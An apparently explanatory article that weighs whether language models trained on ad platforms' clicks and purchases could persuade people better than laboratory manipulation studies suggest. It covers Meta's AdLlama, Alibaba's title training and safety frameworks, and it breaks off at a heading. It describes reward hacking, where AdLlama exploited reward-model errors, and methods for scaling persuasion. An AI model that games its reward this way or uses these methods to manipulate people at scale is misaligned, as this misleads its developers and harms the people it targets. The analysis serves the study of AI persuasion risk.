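# Can platforms that learn from real clicks and purchases persuade better than laboratory studies suggest?

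## What is the argument, and what two kinds of evidence does it compare?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Psychologists, political scientists and marketers have studied it for decades. AI researchers began studying it more recently because language models (programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text) can produce persuasive messages at almost no cost and talk with many people at once.

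Evidence about how well such messages work comes mainly from laboratory studies and advertising platforms. In the studies, many of which now run online, researchers pay people to say what they think, show them a message or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. Platforms such as Google Search, Facebook and Instagram show ads to billions of people and log who clicks and, in many cases, who goes on to buy. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts worldwide advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, about 0.75% of world output.

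The argument is that a language model can learn more about persuasion from platforms' records of clicks and purchases than from laboratory studies, so a model trained on those records could persuade people better than the studies suggest. This is partly a claim about measurement, that clicks and purchases are more informative than survey answers, and partly a claim about training. Laboratory researchers often take a finished model, instruct it to be persuasive and measure the result. Such a test would not show how persuasive a model could become after months of training through interactions with real buyers.

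### One ad on a platform

Suppose a shop that sells running shoes wants to advertise. It uploads one or more versions of an ad, chooses a goal, and states how much reaching that goal is worth to it. Marketers call the action an advertiser wants a conversion, which is usually a purchase, a sign-up or an app install. This shop wants purchases and offers $30 for each (the figures in this example are invented).

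When someone opens the platform's app and there is room for an ad, the platform holds an automatic auction within a fraction of a second. The highest bid does not necessarily win. For each ad in the running, the platform predicts how likely this particular person is to click, and how likely to buy after clicking, and multiplies:

expected value of showing the ad = bid × P(click) × P(purchase, given a click)

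If the platform estimates the two chances for the shoe ad at 2% and 3%, showing it is worth $30 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 1.8 cents. A meal-kit company offers $50 per new customer, but its predicted chances are 1% and 2%, so its ad is worth only 1 cent and loses. Real auctions also consider other factors, such as ad quality, but the predictions have a large effect on which ad wins. They also direct each ad towards the people most likely to respond to it, so two ads that an advertiser wants to compare may reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

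Each time the shoe ad is shown to one person counts as an impression. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, and the conversion rate is the share of clicks (some sources use impressions) that lead to a conversion, here a sale. At the rates in the example, a thousand impressions produce twenty clicks and, on average, 0.6 sales.

The sale happens on the shop's own website, possibly days later. Code on the shop's pages, or a message from its server, reports the sale to the platform, which tries to match the buyer to an earlier impression. The platform then updates its prediction model. Each impression becomes a training example that pairs what the platform knew about the person, the ad and the occasion with the outcome, recorded as 1 for a click or purchase and 0 for neither. A common penalty for a poor prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the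 actual outcome. A model that predicted a 2% chance of a click incurs a penalty of 3.9 if the person clicks and 0.02 if the person does not, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Until the shop's report arrives, the platform records a future customer as a 0, a problem known as delayed feedback.

Clicks and purchases, like donations and signatures, are behavioural outcomes, which are records of what people did rather than what they said they thought or intended. Clicks come sooner and far more often than purchases, so platforms often use them as a proxy, an easily observed measure that stands in for the one that matters.

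So far the platform has learned only which existing ad to show to whom. For the argument to hold, the same outcomes must also train the language model that writes the ads. One common way to do this is to train a second model, called a reward model, on the records to predict how well a text will score. Its predictions then serve as grades for training the language model.

Advertisers can also run experiments on a platform. An A/B test makes two versions of an ad available to different random groups, with no control group that gets neither version. A lift test withholds an ad from a random group and compares that group with people who are eligible to see it. Only the lift test estimates the incremental effect, meaning the purchases that would not have happened without the ad.

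### One participant in a study

A survey-based study is a randomised experiment that measures its results by asking participants about their attitudes, their intentions or how convincing they find a message. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a procedure of this general kind, which Google DeepMind used in nine studies with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers first measure a participant's attitude to a topic, such as an investment or a dietary supplement. They then randomly assign the participant to one of three conditions: no AI, a conversation with a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a conversation with a model given no such explicit instruction. Afterwards they measure the attitude again, set a task that gives the participant a chance to act on it, ask some further questions and explain what the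 study was about.

Suppose (again with invented figures) that support for an investment, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 50 to 58 among people who talked to the AI and from 50 to 52 among people who did not. The estimated effect is (58 − 50) − (52 − 50), or 6 points. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, any difference between the groups other than the conversation should be due to luck, so the researchers can attribute the 6 points to the conversation.

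An ordinary platform record does not allow that inference, because the person who clicked on the shoe ad may have been about to buy shoes anyway. The study also gets an immediate answer on a graded scale from nearly every participant, whereas the shop in the example above records a sale after only about one in 1,700 impressions. But a participant can move a slider by six points out of politeness, and an answer given minutes after a conversation does not show a durable belief change, which is a change in what someone believes or favours that lasts for weeks or months. Even when a study ends with a behavioural task, King cautions that what people do in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict what they do in the world.

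### Four premises

The argument for the platforms' evidence needs all of the following.

1. An optimiser, meaning any procedure that keeps adjusting a system to raise a score, makes the system better at what the score measures.
2. Platforms can score far more messages, on far more people, than laboratories can.
3. What people do is a truer score of persuasion than what they answer.
4. Skill that a model gains this way carries over to persuasion that matters, such as a change in someone's politics or in whom they trust.

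Machine learning systems routinely improve at what they are scored on, and two early pieces of writing applied this to persuasion. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, called persuasion a natural task for machine learning because each attempt is short and feedback is easy to collect in bulk. Barnes also guessed that much of what works on most people is standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of belonging to the right group, all of which a model can learn without careful reasoning. Burtell and Woodside pointed out that a model can write many candidate messages and send only the best, like a politician who has a team of speechwriters and can predict which speech will move the audience. This requires a way to predict which message will work, and a score can rise for the wrong reasons. Burtell and Woodside also relay the concern that a recommendation system, whose target might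 be conversion rate, could improve its score by making users' tastes more predictable. Researchers at Berkeley have shifted the preferences of simulated users, but it was unclear whether real systems do this to people. The direct test of the premise came when researchers trained a language model on clicks.

To illustrate the advantage of volume, Burtell and Woodside describe an AI that encourages patients to exercise and could adjust its messages using what it learned from every other patient, possibly more patients than the most experienced doctor ever meets. An ad platform could learn from buyers in the same way. But the gap between platforms and laboratories is partly a matter of budget. Barnes calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people's time, enough for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, each ending with a report of the person's opinion. That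 is about three thousand times the number of people in Google DeepMind's nine studies, and a large AI company could afford it. So the premise depends on how much more a model learns from a platform's volume than from a smaller number of more informative answers. It also depends on how much of that volume remains when the outcome that counts is a purchase, which is rare, noisy and late.

The best support for the claim that behaviour is a better measure of persuasion than survey answers comes from Barnes's objection to the paid-chat scheme. Asking people what they think straight after trying to persuade them is "not an ideal reward signal", because it captures only short-term effects and because people do not always believe what they say they believe. Burtell and Woodside draw on a distinction made by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who defined an opinion as the answer someone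 usually gives to a question and an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something. Burtell and Woodside argue that the most dangerous effects of persuasion tend to come through attitudes, because attitudes are closer to what people do. Neither point shows that a purchase is a good measure of persuasion, since the buyer may have already decided to buy. Assessing the premise also requires knowing whether survey answers predict what people do, whether laboratories can measure behaviour too (which would end the platforms' monopoly on it), and whether a sale after an ad shows that the ad persuaded anyone.

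On its face, the argument looks weakest in assuming that skill at winning clicks and purchases carries over to persuasion that matters. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process that alters beliefs, yet their examples of AI systems already persuading people include purchases, video views and clicks on search results. Someone can click without changing any significant belief. Some laboratory evidence is also discouraging. King reports that success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another, and that the AI was least effective on health. If skill does not carry over well between investments and vitamins, it is not obvious why it should carry over from selling shoes to influencing elections. This evidence is suggestive at most, though, because those studies tested models acting under instruction, not models trained on outcomes.

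Barnes adds a reason to doubt that short messages change important beliefs. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Barnes expected more from long relationships with AI companions and assistants, which have time that a canvasser lacks. With about $100 million of dedicated effort, Barnes gave a 30% chance that a companion with as much influence on someone's opinions as a partner would exist at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called the figures "very made-up". An ad is much more like a canvasser's visit than a relationship with a companion. The main question is whether rewarding immediate action produces lasting changes of belief. If it doesn't, a platform could still train a system that is excellent at selling products.

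### The dispute over whether a usable score exists

Commenters on internet forums about AI have debated the same question more bluntly. One argues that AI has made no progress towards extraordinary powers of persuasion since about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, despite great progress on other tasks. The commenter's reason is that nobody has a scalable way to measure how persuasive a given reply was, and that social media reach and similar numbers are no substitute. Without such a measure, the commenter says, developers cannot train the skill by trial and error, and models do not pick it up just by learning from ordinary text.

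Others expect trial and error on people to work. One commenter predicts that an AI trained on a large population of real users, for example to earn sales commissions, would become a "super-persuader" as soon as a large company seriously tried it, provided the reward was hard to game. Another suggests testing arguments on simulated people and keeping whatever succeeds. A third thinks that training on outcomes could improve persuasion but calls the feedback loop "pretty long". This commenter expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics well before persuasion, because evolution has already selected strongly for persuasion in humans and hardly at all for mathematics.

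These people disagree less than it seems. They all accept that a model would improve if it had a good score to train on, but they disagree about whether anyone has one. The sceptic's example, reach, is the easiest measure to criticise, because the number of people who saw a post is weak evidence of how it affected them. A purchase costs the buyer money, and a lift test can separate the purchases an ad caused from the rest. The sceptic could reply that even an accurate count of extra sales only measures how well a message sells, and that persuading people of something they are inclined to reject is a different skill. The dispute would then be about whether skill at selling carries over to changing minds, and nobody in these exchanges offers data on that.

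### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The question matters in practice because AI developers publish rules about which dangerous abilities they will test for before releasing a model, and they have not settled how to treat persuasion.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. The company now addresses it through rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Under the update, OpenAI tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that the risk be measurable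 and that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, but the update does not state which of the five persuasion failed to meet.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, returned to the subject of manipulation, listing harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out tiers of capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand. The company's older framework may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting it for reasons related to hacking, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing version to the company's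 new model.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework in September of that year. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google marks the level as exploratory and calls the research behind it nascent. The evidence used to assess it comes largely from the laboratory. According to King, Google bases its manipulation tests, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, on evaluations of the kind used in the nine studies.

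If the argument from platform data is right, such tests underestimate how persuasive a model can be after someone trains it further on clicks and purchases. Google does say that its evaluations should try to account for the systems others are likely to build with a model. The nine studies, as King describes them, varied the models' instructions, which is a much weaker intervention than training on what millions of people bought. OpenAI's preference for monitoring has a different gap, since a developer can watch for misuse of its own products but cannot see what an advertising platform does with the platform's own model.

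## How much more can be learned from a platform's volume of outcomes?

An experiment that compares two messages needs groups large enough for a real difference to stand out from luck. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people or impressions that each group needs:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

The effect is the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far individual outcomes typically lie from their average. The 16 comes from two conventions. Experimenters usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. Chance affects both groups, so the multiplier is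 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7, rounded to 16. The formula squares the effect, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

### One answer against one impression

An outcome that either happens or doesn't has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that it happens. When p is small, the variance is almost equal to p.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | Calculation | Needed in each group |
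|---|---|---|---|
| Click | click-through rate rises from 3.1% to 3.3% | 16 × 0.031 / 0.002² | 124,000 impressions |
| Purchase | 1 in 1,000 impressions, rising by a similar proportion (6.7%) | 16 × 0.001 / 0.000067² | 3.6 million impressions |
| Attitude on a 100-point scale, standard deviation 25 | 1 point | 16 × 625 / 1² | 10,000 people |

On these figures, one survey answer provides about as much information as 12 impressions if the outcome is a click and 360 if it is a purchase. An impression carries little information because nearly all impressions lead to no click or purchase. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2016) points out that the outcomes that matter to online services often vary much more, relative to their average, than outcomes in social science do. In the table, the standard deviation is about 6 times the average for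 clicks and 32 times for purchases, but only half the average for an attitude scale with an average of 50.

Any conversion between answers and impressions is partly arbitrary, since nobody knows whether a one-point shift in attitude is as much persuasion as a 6.7% rise in sales. Detecting a six-point shift, as in the earlier investment example, would take only about 280 people per group. Laboratories can also reduce the variance by asking people for their views beforehand. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required 10,000 people to 3,600.

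Platforms have a cost advantage, but it is much larger for clicks than for purchases. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, a ten-minute session costs $3.33, so two groups of 10,000 people cost about $67,000. If an impression costs one cent (an invented price, in line with the shoe-shop auction), the click comparison costs about $2,500 and the purchase comparison about $71,000, slightly more than the survey. But the advertiser was going to buy impressions anyway, and the platform earns money from them, while a laboratory gets only the answers for its $67,000.

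### The scale of the two kinds of evidence

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers began on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, during three months of 2025. The tests contained about 27 billion observations, counting each person once per test. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, had 76,977 participants, so Meta's tests had about 350,000 times as many observations as that study had participants.

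The sample-size rule shrinks that ratio. With 76,977 people, a laboratory could make fewer than four separate comparisons of the kind in the table's last row. If each of Meta's observations counts as one impression, 27 billion are enough for about 109,000 click comparisons or about 3,800 purchase comparisons. The platform's advantage is then nearly 30,000 to one for clicks and about 1,000 to one for purchases. These ratios are still enormous, but they ignore divergent delivery, which confounds many of the platform's comparisons.

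Meta's observations are also divided among many separate tests. The average test had about 148,000 observations, or 74,000 per group if it compared two ads, which is too few to reliably detect the click improvement in the table. Companies with enormous audiences still run short of data for this reason. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier report that Google wanted more traffic for its experiments even at 10 billion searches a month. Engineers working on a mature product often look for improvements of a fraction of a percent, which take more data to detect.

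### Choosing the best of many messages

Volume also allows an experimenter to search, by testing many messages and keeping the winner. Suppose that K messages differ in their true effects, and that these effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation t. Each test measures a message's effect with some error. The reliability of the measurements, r, is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from real differences between the messages:

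r = t² / (t² + variance of the measurement error)

Reliability is 1 if measurement is perfect and close to 0 if the results are nearly all luck. The winner's expected advantage over the average message is

expected gain = t × √r × m

Here m is how far the best of K random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.5 for 10 messages, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

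The square root appears because luck works in two opposing ways. It spreads the measured effects out to a standard deviation of t/√r, so the winner appears to lead the average by m × t/√r. But on average only a fraction r of that lead is real, so the true lead is r × m × t/√r, or t × √r × m.

Suppose the true effects of different messages on the 100-point attitude scale have a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure), and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25, as before. The experimenter divides the answers equally among the messages. The table gives the expected gain in points.

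| Total answers | Best of 10 messages | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

With 10,000 answers, testing 1,000 messages leaves ten people for each, so luck mostly determines which message wins. With a million answers, testing hundreds of messages becomes worthwhile because r stays high even with that many. But this hundredfold increase in answers only about doubles the best gain in the table, from 1.2 points to 2.5, and the next adds just 0.7 points. The same formula applies to clicks, with different values of t and r.

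Small tests also make the winner look far better than it is. With 10,000 answers and 100 messages, the winner would appear to beat the average message by 6.8 points, but its true advantage would be 0.9 points. Technology companies regularly face this problem. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe winners as a mixture of good ideas and lucky ones, and explain how a company can use its past experiments to estimate how much of each new result is real.

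A platform also needs enough messages to test. According to *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), a company with 250 million experimental units to divide among its tests should run several orders of magnitude more tests than is usual, each much smaller. This assumes that tests cost nothing and that the company has a far larger stock of untested ideas of typical quality. Language models make such a stock more plausible for ads, but if the versions they write are much alike, t will be small and the search will gain little.

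### When a few messages are exceptional

The diminishing returns depend on the bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Some distributions have fat tails, meaning that a few cases lie very far from the average and account for much of the total. Searching through more candidates then produces much larger gains. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo and colleagues, 2020) works out how a company should divide its users among experiments in each situation. If most of the gains come from ordinary improvements, the company should run a few large tests, because a small test is too noisy to show whether an ordinary idea works. If most of the gains come from rare, huge successes, even a small test will usually reveal them, so the company should test many more ideas on fewer users each.

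Whether many small tests are the better strategy depends on how quickly large effects become rare. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of an effect larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α for large x, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The economists showed that many small tests are better when α is below 3, and they estimated α from experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their 2018 draft covers 1,466 experiments, with an average of about 19 million users each. They measured success by the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, as judged from their behaviour. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.5%, about 24 times as big. Their estimate of α was 1.15.

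With a tail this fat, Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a test on one million users would yield 75% of the value of a test on 20 million. Running 20% more experiments with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later draft, in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. Under a bell curve, the expected best of 1,000 candidates is about 30% better than the expected best of 100. With an α of 1.3, the value the economists used in their 2019 overview, the best of 1,000 would typically be about six times as good.

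A platform's volume would help far more than the table of gains suggests if messages behaved like Bing's product changes, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. The Bing experiments tested changes to a search engine, such as different rankings of results, and the economists warn against applying their estimates to other settings. A click-through rate also cannot keep multiplying by six. The 2019 overview mentions fat tails in experiments at Facebook and eBay too, but that evidence also concerns innovations in general rather than persuasive messages.

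Bing's results also depended on the measure. The fat tails appeared in short-run measures. On two measures of users' long-run engagement, which the engineers considered more important, the estimates of α were close to 4, a range in which large tests work better. The measured long-run effects also varied no more than their average standard error, so they could have been almost entirely due to chance, even with 19 million users per test. This seriously weakens the argument from volume, because a platform can have enough data to find what people click today but too little to find what changes their behaviour months later.

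### How much messages really differ

The best public record of how much messages differ in their effects comes from Upworthy, an American media company that became famous for its headlines. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 A/B tests that the company ran between January 2013 and April 2015. For each article, editors wrote several combinations of headline and image, and the website showed each visitor one at random. The archive covers 150,817 combinations, 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks, but has no data on sales.

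Different headlines for the same story could perform very differently. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces one test in which "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew clicks from 0.56% of the people who saw it, while a headline presenting Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to gas fracking drew clicks from 1.24%. This example does not show what is typical, and individual tests were small. The average combination had 3,569 impressions and a click-through rate of 1.52%. By the sample-size rule, a comparison of two such combinations can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 percentage points or more, which is over half the average rate.

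Even so, many tests found differences. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared only headlines that appeared with the same image and opening text in 4,305 of the later experiments. In 67% of the experiments, at least one pair of headlines differed at the 5% significance level. Four equally good headlines form six pairs, so chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 20% of the time. The excess over 20% is strong evidence that headlines really differ.

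The 67% also allows a rough estimate of t. If each test compared four headlines whose true click rates followed a bell curve, the 67% would imply a reliability of about two-thirds. At Upworthy's typical volume, t would then be about 0.27 percentage points, a fifth of the average click-through rate in headline tests. Under the formula, the winner of four headlines would beat the average headline by about 17%, and the winner of 1,000, with the same number of impressions each, would beat it by about 53%. So 250 times the volume would roughly triple the gain.

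These figures may be too high. Upworthy's editors watched results as they arrived and decided when to stop each test, and people who do this tend to stop when luck has made a difference look large. In a correction to the archive, Matias and colleagues also reported that faulty randomisation may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22%. Jung and An left out the tests from that period.

Political campaigns' own experiments provide similar evidence about opinions. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran through a survey company in 2018 and 2020, testing 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. The differences in how much the ads persuaded people were small but large enough to matter to a campaign. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were of limited help in predicting which ads would work, so the campaigns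 had to test them. Searching for the best message does not require a platform, since the campaigns did it with survey answers from roughly 800 respondents per ad.

### Learning from many tests at once

Choosing winners one test at a time wastes much of the information in a large archive, because the result of one test doesn't show which headline will work for the next story. A model trained on thousands of tests can learn what successful headlines have in common and score a new one before anybody sees it. People find it hard to predict which headline will do better. When Ye and colleagues showed participants pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click rates differed significantly and asked which was catchier, the participants' answers were not significantly better than guesses.

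Jung and An had more success with a fairly small language model. Before training on clicks, it picked the better headline in 53.7% of clearly separated pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After training on the earlier tests, it did so in 86.5% of pairs from later tests. That is a large gain from a modest amount of data, since Meta's three months of A/B tests contained about fifty times as many observations as the whole Upworthy archive.

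More records of the same kind may add little. Ye and colleagues trained a simpler model to pick the headline with the most clicks in each test, where guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The model succeeded 44% of the time when trained on 20% of the archive's headline tests, about 3,500, and 46% of the time when trained on 70% of them. A stronger model might make better use of the extra tests, and a platform's ads cover far more products and audiences than one publisher's headlines do. But if this pattern is typical, a medium-sized website can collect enough clicks to learn much of what makes its headlines work, and Meta's greater volume would help mainly with rarer outcomes, such as purchases, and with differences between audiences.

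## What happened when a language model was trained on clicks?

Jung and An's model learned to recognise the better of two headlines. Meta used a model of this kind to train another model, AdLlama, to write Facebook ads, and tested AdLlama with real advertisers in early 2024. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) call the method "reinforcement learning with performance feedback" in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

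AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool that Meta offers to advertisers. An advertiser types an ad, and the model suggests other ways to word it. The advertiser can run up to five versions, edit the suggestions or ignore them. When Meta launched the tool in November 2023, the model behind it had been trained to imitate a larger model's rewrites of existing ads, without data on which rewrites people clicked on. The larger model had written them under instructions such as "make clear" and "empathize".

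### Turning old ads into a judge

Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could upload several texts of their own for one ad. Meta therefore had records of ads that differed only in their main text, with the same image, title and targeting criteria. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. They paired texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner, which gave them about 7 million pairs. Because both texts came from the same ad, differences between, for example, restaurant ads and property ads don't affect the comparison, although the platform may still have shown the two texts to different kinds of people.

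The researchers then trained a reward model to give each text a score, r. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that converts two scores into a chance of winning:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. As with a platform's click predictions, training reduces the average of −ln(P), where P is the formula's probability for the actual winner. Since only the difference between scores matters, the reward model doesn't need to predict a click-through rate. The researchers also tried a model that did predict the rate, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

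The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs that it had not seen in training. Jung and An's model reached 86.5%, but they tested it on clearly separated pairs. The selection criteria for Meta's pairs include no minimum gap, and chance decides the winner of many close pairs. If two equally good texts each have 2,000 impressions and a true click-through rate of 3%, their measured rates will typically differ by about half a percentage point, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the recorded winner.

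A judge that is only slightly better than chance can still be useful, because training uses its judgments on an enormous number of texts. But its mistakes may follow a pattern, which the writing model can then learn to exploit.

### Training the writer

AdLlama began as an improved imitation model, which had also learned from rewrites by human contractors. It was a version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open language model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tenth as many as the largest version. During training, the model received ads from a collection of about 5.5 million human-written texts and wrote a variation of each. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then changed the model in small steps to raise the average value of

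r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the original ad, y is the new version, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it.

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. For each text the model writes, KL compares the probability that the model now gives to that text with the probability that the starting model would have given. It is the average of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. KL is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model more often writes texts that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this drift. The penalty helps to keep the ads readable and close to the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably.

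The last term subtracts α for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers added it because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

These penalties did not solve the problem entirely. As training continued, the scores kept rising, but after a certain point the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, which happens when a model learns to produce text that scores well because of errors in the reward model. To decide which stage of the trained model to keep, Jiang and colleagues monitored progress with a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people which texts they preferred. Clicks alone were therefore not a sufficient guide, and the researchers still needed a small amount of the stated opinion that clicks were supposed to improve on.

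### The test on advertisers

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen advertisers in the United States and the improved imitation model to another 17,632. These 34,849 advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The researchers measured each advertiser's click-through rate on Facebook's mobile feed across all its new ads that sought an immediate response, such as a click or purchase.

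The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%, after adjustment for differences such as the advertisers' earlier rates, industries and budgets. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be trivial or twice the estimate. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the other model, a relative difference of 13%.

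This result is surprisingly uncertain for a platform of Facebook's size. By the sample-size rule, detecting such a rise takes about 124,000 impressions per group. The published regressions imply about 550 impressions per advertiser, or 19 million in total, which would have been far more than enough if Meta had randomised impressions. But Meta randomised advertisers instead, because each advertiser chooses which of the model's suggestions to run.

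All of an advertiser's impressions therefore fell into the same group, and they shared that advertiser's products, customers and skill. Click-through rates before the test varied widely between advertisers, averaging 2.7% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Some advertisers also show many more ads than others, so the chance assignment of a few large ones can shift a group's average. The standard error of the 6.7% estimate was about 3 points, compared with about a quarter of a point if every impression had been an independent trial. The test gave about as much information as 70,000 independent impressions per group, just over half of what the rule requires.

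The same limit would apply to any comparison of this kind between two writers of ads. A platform can compare two texts on separate impressions, but a test of the tool that suggests the texts has only as many independent units as there are advertisers.

### What the 6.7% includes

Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. The extra variations may also explain some of the 6.7% rise in clicks. Meta's delivery system favours an ad's best-performing variations, so an ad with more variations can attract more clicks even if the average variation is no better.

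Other features of the test probably make the effect look too small. The measured rate covers all of an advertiser's eligible ads, including those where the advertiser ignored the model. Only about 26% of the advertisers had made an ad with the tool's help between its launch and the start of the test. If use remained that low, the effect on the ads that contained AdLlama's words could be several times larger than 6.7%. AdLlama was also a small model, trained only once on old ads by human writers, so it never learned how its own ads performed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of training could let a model follow new trends and discover styles that no advertiser had tried.

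For these reasons, 6.7% is a poor estimate of the most that click training can achieve. The result is limited as evidence about persuasion, though. AdLlama beat a model that imitated curated ads, but the test had no group that saw no ad, so it does not show that AdLlama caused any additional sales. Meta also did not compare AdLlama with a model trained on survey answers from a laboratory, which would settle whether platform data are better for training. The researchers describe click-through rate as a proxy for conversion rate and say they used it because conversions were too sparse and noisy.

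### Learning from live tests of the model's own ads

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), a team at Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, trained a model on the results of ads that a model had written. Their first attempt, described in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, failed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs of product titles, and its titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1% of products. They blamed noise in the pairs with few page views. A model trained on pairs with no more than 100 views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. One trained on pairs with more than 500 views picked it 57.6% of the time, close to AdLlama's figure.

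For the second attempt, a model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating the style of successful ads. The team tested these million titles against the human-written ones for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic, and ran an identical test at the same time. If a model's title beat the human one in both tests, the pair received full weight in training, and if the second test did not confirm the win, the pair received half. Larger wins also received more weight.

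The team then trained the writer by direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the score of a text is

β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

Training raises the winner's score above the loser's by making the winning text more likely relative to the losing text. The team tested each stage on another million products.

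| Method | Products for which the model's title won | Click-through rate compared with human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions only | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating one successful ad | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Training on the best title for each product | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| The same, with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.8% |

These results support the claim that testing a model that has only been given instructions can underestimate what it could do after training. Training took the same base model from well below the human writers to slightly above them in real clicks. But about 9 of the roughly 15 points gained came from imitating successful ads, before any training on winning and losing pairs. The platform's records helped identify some of those ads, but anyone with a good collection of examples could try the same thing. When Alibaba used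 the system on all its traffic, the advantage over human titles also shrank to 1.11% more clicks and 1.02% more revenue per thousand views.

### Rewards for conversions

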